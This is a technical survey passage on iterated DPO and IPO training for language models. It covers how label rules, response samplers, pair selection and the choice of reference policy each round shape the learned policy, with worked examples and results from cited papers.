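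Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, changes the objective. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the win probability itself against responses from a fixed sampler μ:

maximise P(π ≻ μ | x) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, note that the solution has the same form as before, with the average win probability in place of the reward:

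π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(P(a ≻ μ | x)/β) / Z(x)

Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap h between two responses can never exceed 1. For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = ( log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The target log-ratio is 1/(2β), so the target for h is 1/2. This limits the effect of a single label, even on a model that memorises it.

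*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target for exaggerating the difference between close responses and understating the difference between clearly unequal ones. The switch from exaggerating to understating happens at a win probability of σ(1/2), or about 0.62. The criticism applies when the label always goes to the likelier winner. If the label is instead drawn according to the win probability P, the average target is P − 1/2, so close pairs get smaller gaps. At P = 0.7, for example, 30% of the targets are −1/2 and the average is 0.2.

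The table compares these targets for two responses that the reference policy is equally likely to write. Each cell gives the target gap h and the resulting probability of a at β = 0.1.

| Loss and label rule | P = 0.55 | P = 0.7 | P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, drawn or soft labels | 0.20; 88% | 0.85; 99.98% | 2.94; almost 100% |
| DPO, likelier winner | infinite; 100% | infinite; 100% | infinite; 100% |
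| DPO, likelier winner, smoothing of 0.1 | 2.20; almost 100% | 2.20; almost 100% | 2.20; almost 100% |
| IPO, drawn or soft labels | 0.05; 62% | 0.20; 88% | 0.45; 98.9% |
| IPO, likelier winner | 0.50; 99.3% | 0.50; 99.3% | 0.50; 99.3% |

### Repeated labels and label noise

When P is unknown, repeating the comparison gives an estimate of it. *iREPO* (2024) does this during training. Several people or language models vote on each pair, and a squared-error loss fits the implicit reward gap to the log-odds of the vote share.

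With n labels, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). At P = 0.7, the gap is 0.85, and 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.22. At β = 0.1, this becomes a standard error of 2.2 in the log-ratio. With ten labels, the standard error of the gap is 0.69, almost as large as the gap. If the vote is unanimous, the estimated target is again infinite. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, so that a vote of three to zero gives a gap of 1.95.

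Labelling the same pair repeatedly uses budget that could pay for new comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive, while generating more responses is cheap. If a model shares parameters across pairs, one label on each of 100 similar pairs determines their common gap about as well as 100 labels on a single pair, and the model sees more varied text. Repeated labels are most useful on a small subset of pairs, to measure how random the oracle is.

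Some labels are mistakes. If a fraction ε of them flip at random, a true win probability of P appears as (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P). With 10% of labels flipped, a win probability of 0.7 appears as 0.66, and the target gap (the log-odds of winning) falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The more likely winner stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

At P = 0.7, 30% of correctly drawn labels go against the likelier winner. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a score for the agreement between model and annotator, which approaches −1 when the model confidently contradicts the label. A label with such a score may be an error, but it may also be one of the correctly drawn 30%. Removing every label that goes against the likelier winner would make the training target infinite again.

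### Labels in theory and in practice

Kim and colleagues assume that labels are sampled from the win probabilities in their proof that on-policy DPO converges to the target policy π*. Their experiments use a different rule. In the summarisation experiment, the policy generates two summaries of each post, and a reward model's scores determine the label. Lanchantin and colleagues also label by score, as do many other published versions of iterated DPO. With such labels, an unconstrained model has no finite target, so π* does not minimise the loss.

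The choice between sampling labels and ranking by score matters most for close pairs, which are common when both responses come from the same policy. A reward difference of 0.02 implies a win probability of 0.505. With sampled labels, the updates for such a pair almost cancel on average. Ranking always favours the same response, and the update is as large as it would be for a clear winner. If the reward model slightly prefers longer answers, ranking can therefore consistently train the policy to write longer ones.

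Ranking does have a practical advantage in that, unlike drawn and soft labels, it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

### Training on reward differences

When the oracle is a reward model, the engineer can skip labels and fit the implicit reward gap h to the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b). Researchers call this reward distillation. The simplest version minimises the squared error between h and this difference.

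A drawn label gives a noisy estimate of the reward difference between two responses. If responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, two exact differences are enough to determine the whole target policy, whereas 100 drawn labels comparing A and B still leave a standard error of about 0.21 on their gap of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With n comparisons per round, their error bound for on-policy reward distillation falls as 1/n, while their bound for on-policy DPO falls as 1/√n. Both bounds also include a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The 1/n rate holds only if the policy can represent the reward model's preferences exactly; otherwise, the rate for reward distillation is also 1/√n.

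The error of reward distillation stops falling once it reaches a floor set by the reward model's error. If the reward model overestimates a difference by 0.3, more comparisons only reproduce that mistake more precisely. DPO with labels from the same reward model has the same problem. The faster rate is measured in queries to the reward model, which cost little, and not in the human labels used to train it. Noise in those human labels contributes to this floor, so reward distillation doesn't reduce the number of people needed to find out what people want.

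Kim and colleagues also adapt a soft-label method called preference distillation to the training loop. The current policy writes both responses, the reward model supplies the soft label, and the penalty keeps π_0 as its reference in every round. Because the scale of their reward model was arbitrary, they multiplied the reward difference by an adjustable factor, set to 100, before applying σ. A larger factor pushes the labels closer to 0 or 1. At 100, a reward difference of 0.01 gives a soft label of 0.73, and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.993.

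After three rounds on chat prompts, preference distillation had a length-corrected win rate of 44.0% against a fixed opponent, and DPO had 45.4%. Without the correction, the win rates were 44.1% and 43.5%. The faster theoretical rate had no visible effect on quality here, perhaps because sampling noise in the labels was not the main source of error. The DPO run ranked responses by score, so its labels had no sampling noise.

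### Preference probabilities from a fitted model

Human labels don't come with a win probability, but a model can estimate one. Zhang and colleagues call their version DP3O, for Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization. They first fit a preference model to the human labels, then use its estimate P̂ to soften the labels on the same pairs. If a⁺ is the recorded winner, the training target is

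w + (1 − w) P̂(a⁺ ≻ a⁻ | x)

where w is the weight on the original label. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at w = 0 the target is the model's estimate alone. With w = 0.5 and P = P̂ = 0.7, the target for a is 0.85 if the label favours a and 0.35 if it favours b. The average is still 0.7, but the targets vary half as much as the original labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that replacing drawn labels with the true probabilities never increases the variance of the loss. The reduction can be large. At the start of training σ(h) = 0.5, so for P = 0.7 the loss has an average slope of −0.2, and the random label adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46, which a soft label removes. But an estimated probability can be wrong, so soft labels help when the noise they remove outweighs the bias they introduce. The error bound that Zhang and colleagues derive includes a penalty proportional to (1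 − w) times the average error in P̂.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, a large reward model stood in for human preferences, and policies with 2.8 billion parameters learned from its labels. The reported score is the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. Offline DPO scored 63.3%, DPO with constant smoothing 54.7% and DP3O 68.0%. Since smoothing every pair equally lowered the score, DP3O's gain over DPO came from using probabilities that differed between pairs. Iterated DPO reached 72.7% after three rounds but took 2.67 hours of training, against 1.55 for DP3O. Zhang and colleagues describe these two methods as comparable, which understates a difference of almost five points.

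Flipping labels at random changed the ranking of the methods. With 30% flipped, DP3O scored 59.6%, iterated DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, DP3O scored 39.9% and offline DPO 37.6%, while iterated DPO fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. At that noise level, even a true win probability of 0.9 appears as 0.54 in the labels, and a soft label of 0.54 produces a very small update. Iterated DPO instead treated each label from the poor preference model as certain, and each round added more of these labels.

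Zhang and colleagues also tried soft labels in the iterated loop, keeping the preference model and procedure the same. The score rose from 72.7% to 74.3%. This is the most direct comparison of label rules in iterated training, but a 1.6-point difference on about 2,500 test prompts could easily be due to chance.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a result less favourable to soft labels. Furuta and colleagues took soft labels from a language model judge and trained policies to write plans for everyday tasks. When these plans were compared with those of the larger model PaLM 2-L, the policy trained by DPO on the likelier winner won 83.2% of the time, and the one trained by DPO on soft labels won 76.0%. Yet training on soft labels gave more accurate predictions of the judge's preferences. Furuta and colleagues explain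 that each test used the policy's single most probable response, and that even when a policy fits the win probabilities exactly, this can still be a low-reward response that was also the most probable under the reference policy.

That explanation involves the KL penalty as much as the labels. Training on soft labels leads to the target policy for the chosen β, whereas training on winner labels keeps moving the policy past it. If policies further from the reference score better on the test, lowering β may bring the same benefit. A comparison at one value of β cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of a weaker KL penalty.

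Furuta and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies h by 2P − 1 inside the DPO loss. At P = 0.7 the first update is the same size as with a soft label, but the target remains infinite. At P = 0.5 there is no update, whereas a soft label pulls the gap back towards zero. This method won 85.5% of the comparisons on the planning task, and it also did best in their online tests, whether the labels came from a reward model or from the policy's own implicit rewards. If two responses really are equally good, zero is the correct gap, and the soft label's pull corrects any drift that other pairs have caused, though Furuta and colleagues regard that pull as unnecessary.

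### Choosing a rule

When each pair has one human label, the labels are already draws from P, so it is sensible to keep them all, including those that go against the majority. Making only one pass over the data, smoothing the labels or using IPO's finite target will limit memorisation.

If the oracle supplies a reliable probability P, soft labels are better than sampled ones, because sampling from a known P adds noise but no information. The probability needs to be checked, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple test that sorts predictions into ten bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of labels that agree. The order of the two responses must not depend on the label, or every label will be 1. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* sets the order by hashing the text of the responses.

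Marking the more likely winner makes sense when one response really is better and P falls below 1 only because the judge makes random mistakes, as when a program that checks mathematics occasionally fails. Ranking is also reasonable when the order of the scores is trustworthy but their scale is arbitrary. In both cases, ties and near-ties should be left out or given a target of 1/2.

The choice is harder when people really disagree. If 55% of people prefer a and 45% prefer b, labelling a as the winner trains the policy as though everyone preferred a. Soft or drawn labels preserve the split in the target, but at β = 0.1 the policy in the table writes b only 12% of the time. For a 70 to 30 split, the same β reduces that to 0.02%. The policy's probabilities match the shares of people only at β = 1, so an engineer who wants a minority's preferred answers to keep some probability after training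 has to consider both β and the label rule.

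## Choosing which responses are compared

The sampler, written μ, selects the response pairs for training, and the label rule then determines how each pair is used. A poor sampler wastes labels. The choice of sampler can also change the learned policy, even with unlimited labels, unless the oracle's preferences fit a reward exactly.

### How the sampler enters the solution

Number the possible responses to a prompt from 1 to K. Let P_ij be the probability that the oracle prefers i to j, and μ_j the probability that the sampler draws j. If the sampler draws both responses independently, the average win probability of response i against it is

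(Pμ)_i = Σ_j P_ij μ_j

Write θ_i for the implicit reward β log(π_i/π_ref,i). With drawn labels, IPO fits each gap θ_i − θ_j to an average target of P_ij − 1/2 by least squares. At the minimum, the errors for each response cancel once weighted by how often the sampler draws its opponents:

Σ_j μ_j [θ_i − θ_j − (P_ij − 1/2)] = 0

The sum Σ_j μ_j θ_j is the same for every i, so θ_i equals (Pμ)_i plus a constant. This recovers the IPO solution given earlier, in the notation that Chen and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

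π_i ∝ π_ref,i exp((Pμ)_i/β)

DPO has no such formula, but a similar condition determines its solution. Let Q_ij = σ(θ_i − θ_j) be the win probability that the trained policy implies. The slope of the expected DPO loss for a pair is Q_ij − P_ij, and setting the weighted total to zero for each response gives

(P − Q)μ = 0

DPO therefore matches each response's average win probability against the sampler, but it may get the individual win probabilities wrong. The fitted average, Σ_j μ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j), rises with θ_i, so a response with a higher true average must also have a higher implicit reward. The implicit rewards from IPO and DPO thus rank responses in the same order, by average win probability against the sampler. A highly ranked response can still have a low probability if the reference policy almost never generates it.

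IPO's reward gap equals the difference in average win probability. DPO's gap is at least four times as large because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so DPO moves the policy further at the same β.

All of this assumes that the sampler can draw every response. If μ_i is zero, response i never appears in the loss and any value of θ_i fits equally well. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's set of solutions depends on which responses the sampler can produce. In a real language model, parameters shared with other responses determine the missing values, and there are no labels to test those values against.

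### When the sampler makes no difference

If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards r, setting θ = r makes Q equal to P. The condition then holds for every μ, so DPO reaches the same policy regardless of the sampler.

Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is independent of the sampler μ only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When μ puts almost all its probability on two responses, i and j, DPO has to fit P_ij almost exactly. If the same implicit rewards θ are right for every sampler, they must therefore fit every pair, so P_ij = σ(θ_i − θ_j) for all i and j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. For any other preferences, DPO finds a Bradley–Terry approximation that depends on μ. More labels reduce the noise in this approximation but not its dependence on μ.

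Even this exception does not apply to IPO. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, IPO's gap between A and B is 0.12 when the sampler nearly always draws A and 0.11 when it nearly always draws C.

### A winner that comes second

Take three responses with these win probabilities:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 0.55, P(1 ≻ 3) = 0.55, P(2 ≻ 3) = 0.95

Response 1 beats both others, so it is the Condorcet winner. But under a uniform sampler, its average win probability is (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.53, while response 2 has (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.95)/3 = 0.63. Response 2 ranks first because it beats response 3 with probability 0.95, although it loses to response 1.

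We now run IPO for several rounds with β = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference, drawing each round's responses from the latest policy. Each cell lists the values for responses 1, 2 and 3.

| Round | Sampler | Average win probability | Policy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.63, 0.33 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 |
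| 3 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.29 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.06 |

After round one the policy rarely produces response 3, so response 2 has few chances to beat it, and response 1 becomes the most likely in round two. In later rounds the probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 settle near 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05.

The repair works only if the sampler draws response 3 less than one time in nine, because the lead of response 1 over response 2 is 0.05 − 0.45μ_3. At β = 1, the first round moves the policy's probabilities for the three responses only to about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Response 3 keeps more than a quarter of the draws, and response 2 stays ahead however many rounds follow.

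DPO makes a larger version of the same mistake. In round one with β = 0.1, it fits a probability of 0.39 that response 1 beats response 2, when the true probability is 0.55, and the policy writes response 2 about 99% of the time. With unlimited labels, round two would correct this and raise the policy's probability of response 1 to 0.88. But only about 2% of the pairs in round two compare responses 1 and 2, and nearly all the rest pair response 2 with itself. A loop that draws two responses per prompt would probably never sample the pair needed for the correction.

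### How far a better sampler can help

Chen and colleagues prove that for any sampler μ fixed in advance, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first. If the sampler can depend on the preferences, there is always one that makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first. One such sampler draws the winner almost every time and otherwise draws uniformly from all responses, so every response can still be sampled. This works because the winner scores 1/2 against itself and every other response scores less than 1/2 against it.

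When there is no Condorcet winner, a similar result holds for the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it with probability above 1/2. There is always a sampler that ranks the whole set above the other responses, though the order within the set may mean little. If the set contains a cycle, sampling from the latest policy can make the policy oscillate.

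Getting the full order right is harder, and for some transitive preferences no sampler can do it. Suppose four responses have the order 1, 2, 3, 4, with these win probabilities:

- P(1 ≻ 2) = 0.75, P(1 ≻ 3) = 0.75 and P(1 ≻ 4) = 0.5
- P(2 ≻ 3) = 1 and P(2 ≻ 4) = 0.75
- P(3 ≻ 4) = 0.625

Response 1 scores above response 2 only if the sampler draws those two responses more than half the time in total, and response 3 scores above response 4 only if it draws responses 3 and 4 more than two thirds of the time, so the sampler cannot produce both orderings.

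The problem does not arise when preferences are strongly transitive. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average is at least as high under any sampler. The preferences in the three-response example are not strongly transitive because response 1 does worse against response 3 than response 2 does.

It is uncertain how often real preferences violate strong transitivity. Chen and colleagues built 7,497 sets of win probabilities from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, each covering four responses to one prompt. Of these, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle. The remaining third were neither, so some sampler could reverse part of their order. But Chen and colleagues picked a rating category at random for each pair of responses, such as helpfulness for one pair and verbosity for another, which probably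 creates more inconsistency than a person comparing whole responses would show.

These theorems also don't settle which sampler to use in practice, because the right one depends on win probabilities that nobody knows beforehand. Drawing responses from the current policy is a reasonable guess, since a trained policy tends to produce better responses than a uniform sampler. This choice can still fail, as the example with β = 1 shows.

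### Samplers that favour good responses

Even when the ranking is safe, the sampler affects how strongly the policy prefers the top responses. Under IPO, the gap between i and j is

θ_i − θ_j = Σ_k μ_k (P_ik − P_jk)

so it depends on how much better i does than j against the opponents that the sampler draws. Suppose A and B are good responses with rewards 1 and 0, and all the other responses are poor, with reward −5. Against a poor response, A wins 99.8% of the time and B wins 99.3%, so the comparison hardly separates them. Against A or B itself, the difference is 23 percentage points.

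If the sampler draws poor responses 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the gap is 0.027. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the policy produces A about 1.3 times as often as B. With the same oracle, if the sampler draws poor responses only 10% of the time, the gap is 0.21 and the policy produces A eight times as often as B.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for strongly transitive preferences, moving the sampler towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between i and j whenever i's advantage over j comes mainly against highly ranked opponents. They show that this condition holds for pairs of good responses when a few reasonably distinct good responses stand well above a long tail of poor ones, as is probably the case for many prompts.

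Their result for DPO is weaker. Shifting the sampler slightly towards uniform, or towards the response the policy ranks last, reduces a weighted average of the gaps, up to an error that is small only when the gaps are large. This result cannot apply to exact Bradley–Terry preferences, where the sampler does not affect DPO's solution.

A sharper policy distinguishes good responses from very good ones, but its responses also vary less. In iterated training, that policy generates the responses for the next round, so the loss of variety can compound over many rounds until the policy collapses to a narrow set of responses.

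### Current responses and older ones

The basic loop draws both responses from π_t, so μ is the current policy. Kim and colleagues show that on-policy sampling improves coverage as training proceeds, which speeds up convergence. Other methods use bonuses for uncertain responses to the same end. However, π_t may generate two nearly identical responses, and the model learns little from a comparison between them.

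Engineers can also mix in a fixed source μ_0, such as an earlier model or an existing dataset:

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ_0

Here λ is the on-policy share of the data. Mixing in older data usually widens the range of sampled responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found, using 2,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, that every starting policy tended to give its own responses higher probability than responses from other sources. The older data therefore contain responses that the current policy would seldom produce.

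That variety has a drawback in the three-response example. With a uniform μ_0 and λ = 0.5, response 3 makes up at least a sixth of the draws in every round, which is above the threshold of one ninth, so response 2 always stays ahead. For response 1 to lead in round two, λ has to exceed about 0.75. Mixing in older data can also stabilise the loop when preferences are cyclic, so the best share of older data depends on which problem is present.

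How the engineer mixes the responses also matters. Drawing each response independently from μ_t with λ = 0.5 gives 25% of pairs with two current responses, 25% with two older ones and 50% with one of each. Combining a file of old labelled pairs with a file of new ones gives no pairs with one of each. The labels then rank responses within each group but don't directly compare the groups. Only responses that occur in both groups, or parameters that the model shares between them, connect the two rankings.

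### Best against worst

Many versions of the loop train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of K responses, as Lanchantin and colleagues do. The baseline in the iterated DPO runs in *BEACON* (2025), for example, draws 16 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. *BEACON* proposes a method that starts with three and decides after each further draw whether another is worth the computation.

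If no scores tie, the best of K responses lies on average at the K/(K + 1) quantile of the policy's own scores, and the worst at the 1/(K + 1) quantile. These are the 67th and 33rd percentiles for K = 2, the 80th and 20th for K = 4, and the 94th and 6th for K = 16. At K = 16, the best response comes from the middle half of the distribution only 1% of the time. The comparisons then include very few responses with middling scores, so no single μ describes the sampler.

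The labels change too. As with any rule that marks the likelier winner, the target gap is infinite.

A variant with a finite target shows what the selection does. Suppose the preferred response always comes from a distribution p⁺ and the rejected one comes independently from p⁻. Given two responses a and b, the odds that a is the one labelled preferred are p⁺(a)p⁻(b)/(p⁺(b)p⁻(a)). DPO fits the logarithm of these odds, which gives

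π ∝ π_ref (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β)

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if p⁻ is the reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy is p⁺, so it imitates the preferred responses. At smaller β, it moves further from the reference than p⁺ does. For example, if p⁺ is the best of 4 draws from the reference and p⁻ is a fresh draw, then at β = 0.1 the target policy is equivalent to taking the best of 31 draws. The oracle's win probabilities enter the formula only through the ranking they imply, while β and the number of draws, K, determine how far the policy moves.

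*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses the same kind of relation to derive how rejected responses should be sampled for DPO to reach a target policy π*. If the preferred responses come from the reference policy, the rejected ones should come from a distribution proportional to π_ref (π_ref/π*)^β. Since π* favours high rewards, this amounts to sampling from the reference with each response reweighted by exp(−r), which makes poor responses more likely. Sampling this way requires knowing the reward, which training is meant to find.

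Experiments suggest that the preferred response matters more than the rejected one. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Khaki and colleagues found in 2024 that pairing the best response with the worst worked about as well as pairing it with a random one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that results improve as the preferred response gets better, but recommends a rejected response about two standard deviations below the policy's mean reward rather than the worst available. In practice, it uses the best of all n draws as the preferred response and the lowest of five random draws as the rejected one. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is closer to the mean than the paper recommends.

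Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of pairing rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models, used a language model as the judge and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the pairs each rule selected. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The mean covers the three tests shown and a fourth on truthfulness.

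| Pairing rule | Responses judged per prompt | Mean | Mathematics | Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 28.9 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 2 | 12.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 25.9 |
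| 32B model against 0.6B model | 0 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 31.6 |

Comparing responses with a wide quality gap clearly helped on average. But pairing the best response with the worst was no better than random pairing at mathematics, and it made the model worse at following checkable instructions. Most of its advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, and from the truthfulness test.

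The rule in the table's last row uses no judge and always marks the response from the larger Qwen 3 model as preferred. It had the highest mean with DPO, but its results fell sharply with IPO and with SimPO, another relative of DPO. A separate reward model trained on its pairs gained 10 points, compared with 27.8 for one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair.

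The responses came from 30 models of very different ability, and the dataset stayed fixed during training. In iterated DPO, all the candidates usually come from one policy, so the gaps between them are much smaller.

### Choosing pairs to save labels

Since generating a response costs less than getting a human label, an engineer can sample eight responses, consider all 28 pairs and pay to have one labelled.

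*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* derives a criterion for that choice. Let g be the gradient of a pair's implicit reward gap with respect to the model's parameters, and let Σ be the average of ggᵀ over the selected pairs. A direction in which Σ is large is one that the labels measure well. Let I be the Fisher information matrix of the policy, which records how strongly each direction affects the probabilities of the responses that the policy writes. With n labels, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is, up to constants,

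tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n

The best selection minimises this trace by using labels on directions that matter to the policy and that other pairs measure poorly. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so the choice of pairs affects the error but not the target. Computing the criterion requires the optimum, which is unknown, so the proposed method substitutes the starting policy. Its guarantee holds only when the two are close.

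In simulations with a very uneven starting policy, pairs drawn from that policy did poorly, and extra labels brought little improvement, because the same few responses were compared repeatedly. Uniformly drawn pairs did better, and the optimised selection did best. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, models trained on an optimised half of the 160,800 pairs also had a higher win rate than models trained on an arbitrary half. Both experiments used only pairs selected before training began, so they don't establish how the method works over repeated rounds.

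Choosing pairs by the policy's implicit rewards takes less computation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), where h is the reward gap. This product is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Labels are less informative when the gap is wide because the policy can already predict them.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested this in iterated DPO with LLaMA-3-8B. They drew eight responses per prompt and used a reward model in place of human annotators. Labelling the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap worked better than labelling a random pair, which worked better than labelling the pair with the largest gap. Over several rounds, the smallest-gap rule kept improving the model, while random pairs brought little or no further gain. In a related test that compared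 pairs across prompts, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate. They also found it better to spend more of the labelling budget in early rounds than in late ones.

This result is compatible with the evidence for wide gaps because the two concern different quantities. Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with a wide gap in estimated quality, while Yang and colleagues select pairs with a narrow gap in the policy's implicit reward. A pair can have both when one response is much better but the implicit reward does not yet reflect the difference. Such a pair has a reliable label and still produces a large update.

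*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result for online DPO. It compared random selection of pairs with an active method on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, with large differences between runs. Active selection kept accuracy within half a point of the starting level. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

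Their method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. The second step uses the rule that did worse than random selection for Yang and colleagues. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this method, but provides little evidence about choosing pairs with narrow gaps.

Errors in the implicit rewards also affect any rule based on them. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with separately trained reward models. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training set, but on other prompts and responses the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. In iterated DPO, the policy writes new kinds of responses each round, and the implicit reward is least accurate on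 these. A small gap in implicit reward may also mean only that two responses are nearly the same. The criterion based on Σ avoids this problem because such pairs have a small g.

When no reward function fits the preferences, the choice of pairs also changes the target that DPO estimates, not just the error in the estimate. If an engineer knows the win probabilities in the three-response example and labels only the closest pairs, 1 against 2 and 1 against 3, DPO correctly ranks response 1 first but gives responses 2 and 3 equal implicit rewards, although 2 beats 3 95% of the time. Labelling only the most lopsided pair, 2 against 3, gives no information about response 1. Labelling some random pairs alongside the selected ones keeps all three comparisons in the data.

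## Choosing the reference policy for each round

DPO fits the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, so the same labels produce different policies when the reference changes. Researchers use "iterated DPO" both for the loop that keeps π_0 as its reference and for the loop that resets the reference to the previous round's policy. The two loops may differ only in the line of code that selects a checkpoint, but they can produce very different models over many rounds.

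### How a moving reference compounds

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, labels are unlimited draws from the win probabilities, and every round minimises the loss exactly. If the reference policy is fixed at π_0, every round then has the same target policy, proportional to π_0 exp(r/β). In practice, fresh comparisons only correct errors from earlier rounds.

With the previous policy as reference, round two multiplies π_1 by exp(r/β), and π_1 already contains that factor. After K rounds,

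π_K ∝ π_0 exp(K r/β)

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy after K rounds is the same as one trained against the fixed reference π_0 with KL strength β/K. The penalty for departing from π_0 therefore gets weaker every round, even though β never changes. As K grows, the policy approaches one that produces only the response with the highest reward.

If responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the starting policy is uniform and β = 0.5, then a fixed reference gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after every round. With a moving reference, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after two rounds and 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00 after three, and by the tenth round the policy produces B only about once in 22,000 responses.

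Kim and colleagues, who derive the formula for K rounds, advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO. They argue that this maximises the reward without learning the preferences. In the example, the oracle prefers A to B with probability 0.62, but the policy's predicted probability, calculated from its log-ratios to π_0, is 0.82 after three rounds with a moving reference and 0.99 after ten.

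Updating the reference policy after each run compounds the effect of training, even without new responses. An engineer who trains three times on one fixed dataset, setting the reference to the latest policy after each run, gets the same policy as from a single run at β/3.

Moving the reference policy each round also weakens the overall KL penalty, which makes comparisons with a fixed reference easy to misread. After three rounds at β = 0.1, a run with a moving reference has an overall KL strength of 0.033, compared with 0.1 for a run with a fixed reference. Any difference between the two runs may come from the weaker penalty alone. A fairer test would use β = 0.3 for the moving reference.

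### References that move part of the way

Chen and colleagues analyse a reference between these extremes, a geometric mixture of the current policy and the starting one:

π_ref,t ∝ π_t^α π_0^(1−α)

The reference policy for each round can be a geometric mixture of a fixed reference and the previous round's policy. The reference tracking parameter α sets the mixture, with 0 giving the fixed reference and 1 giving the previous round's policy. The DPO loss uses only the ratio of the reference probabilities of two responses, so the mixture's normalising constant cancels. Computing the loss therefore requires the probabilities from both models, but no separate model for the mixture.

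To find where this loop ends, write u_t for log(π_t/π_0), ignoring constants that are the same for every response. Each exact round gives

u_{t+1} = αu_t + r/β

Starting from zero, u becomes r/β multiplied by 1, then by 1 + α, then by 1 + α + α², and so on. For α below 1 this sum approaches 1/(1 − α), so the limit is

π_∞ ∝ π_0 exp(r/(β(1 − α)))

The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C in the example.

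| Round | Fixed reference, α = 0 | α = 0.5 | Previous policy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

The loop converges to the policy that a fully moving reference reaches after two rounds at α = 0.5, and after ten rounds at α = 0.9. For most purposes, the ten-round policy gives only a single response to each prompt.

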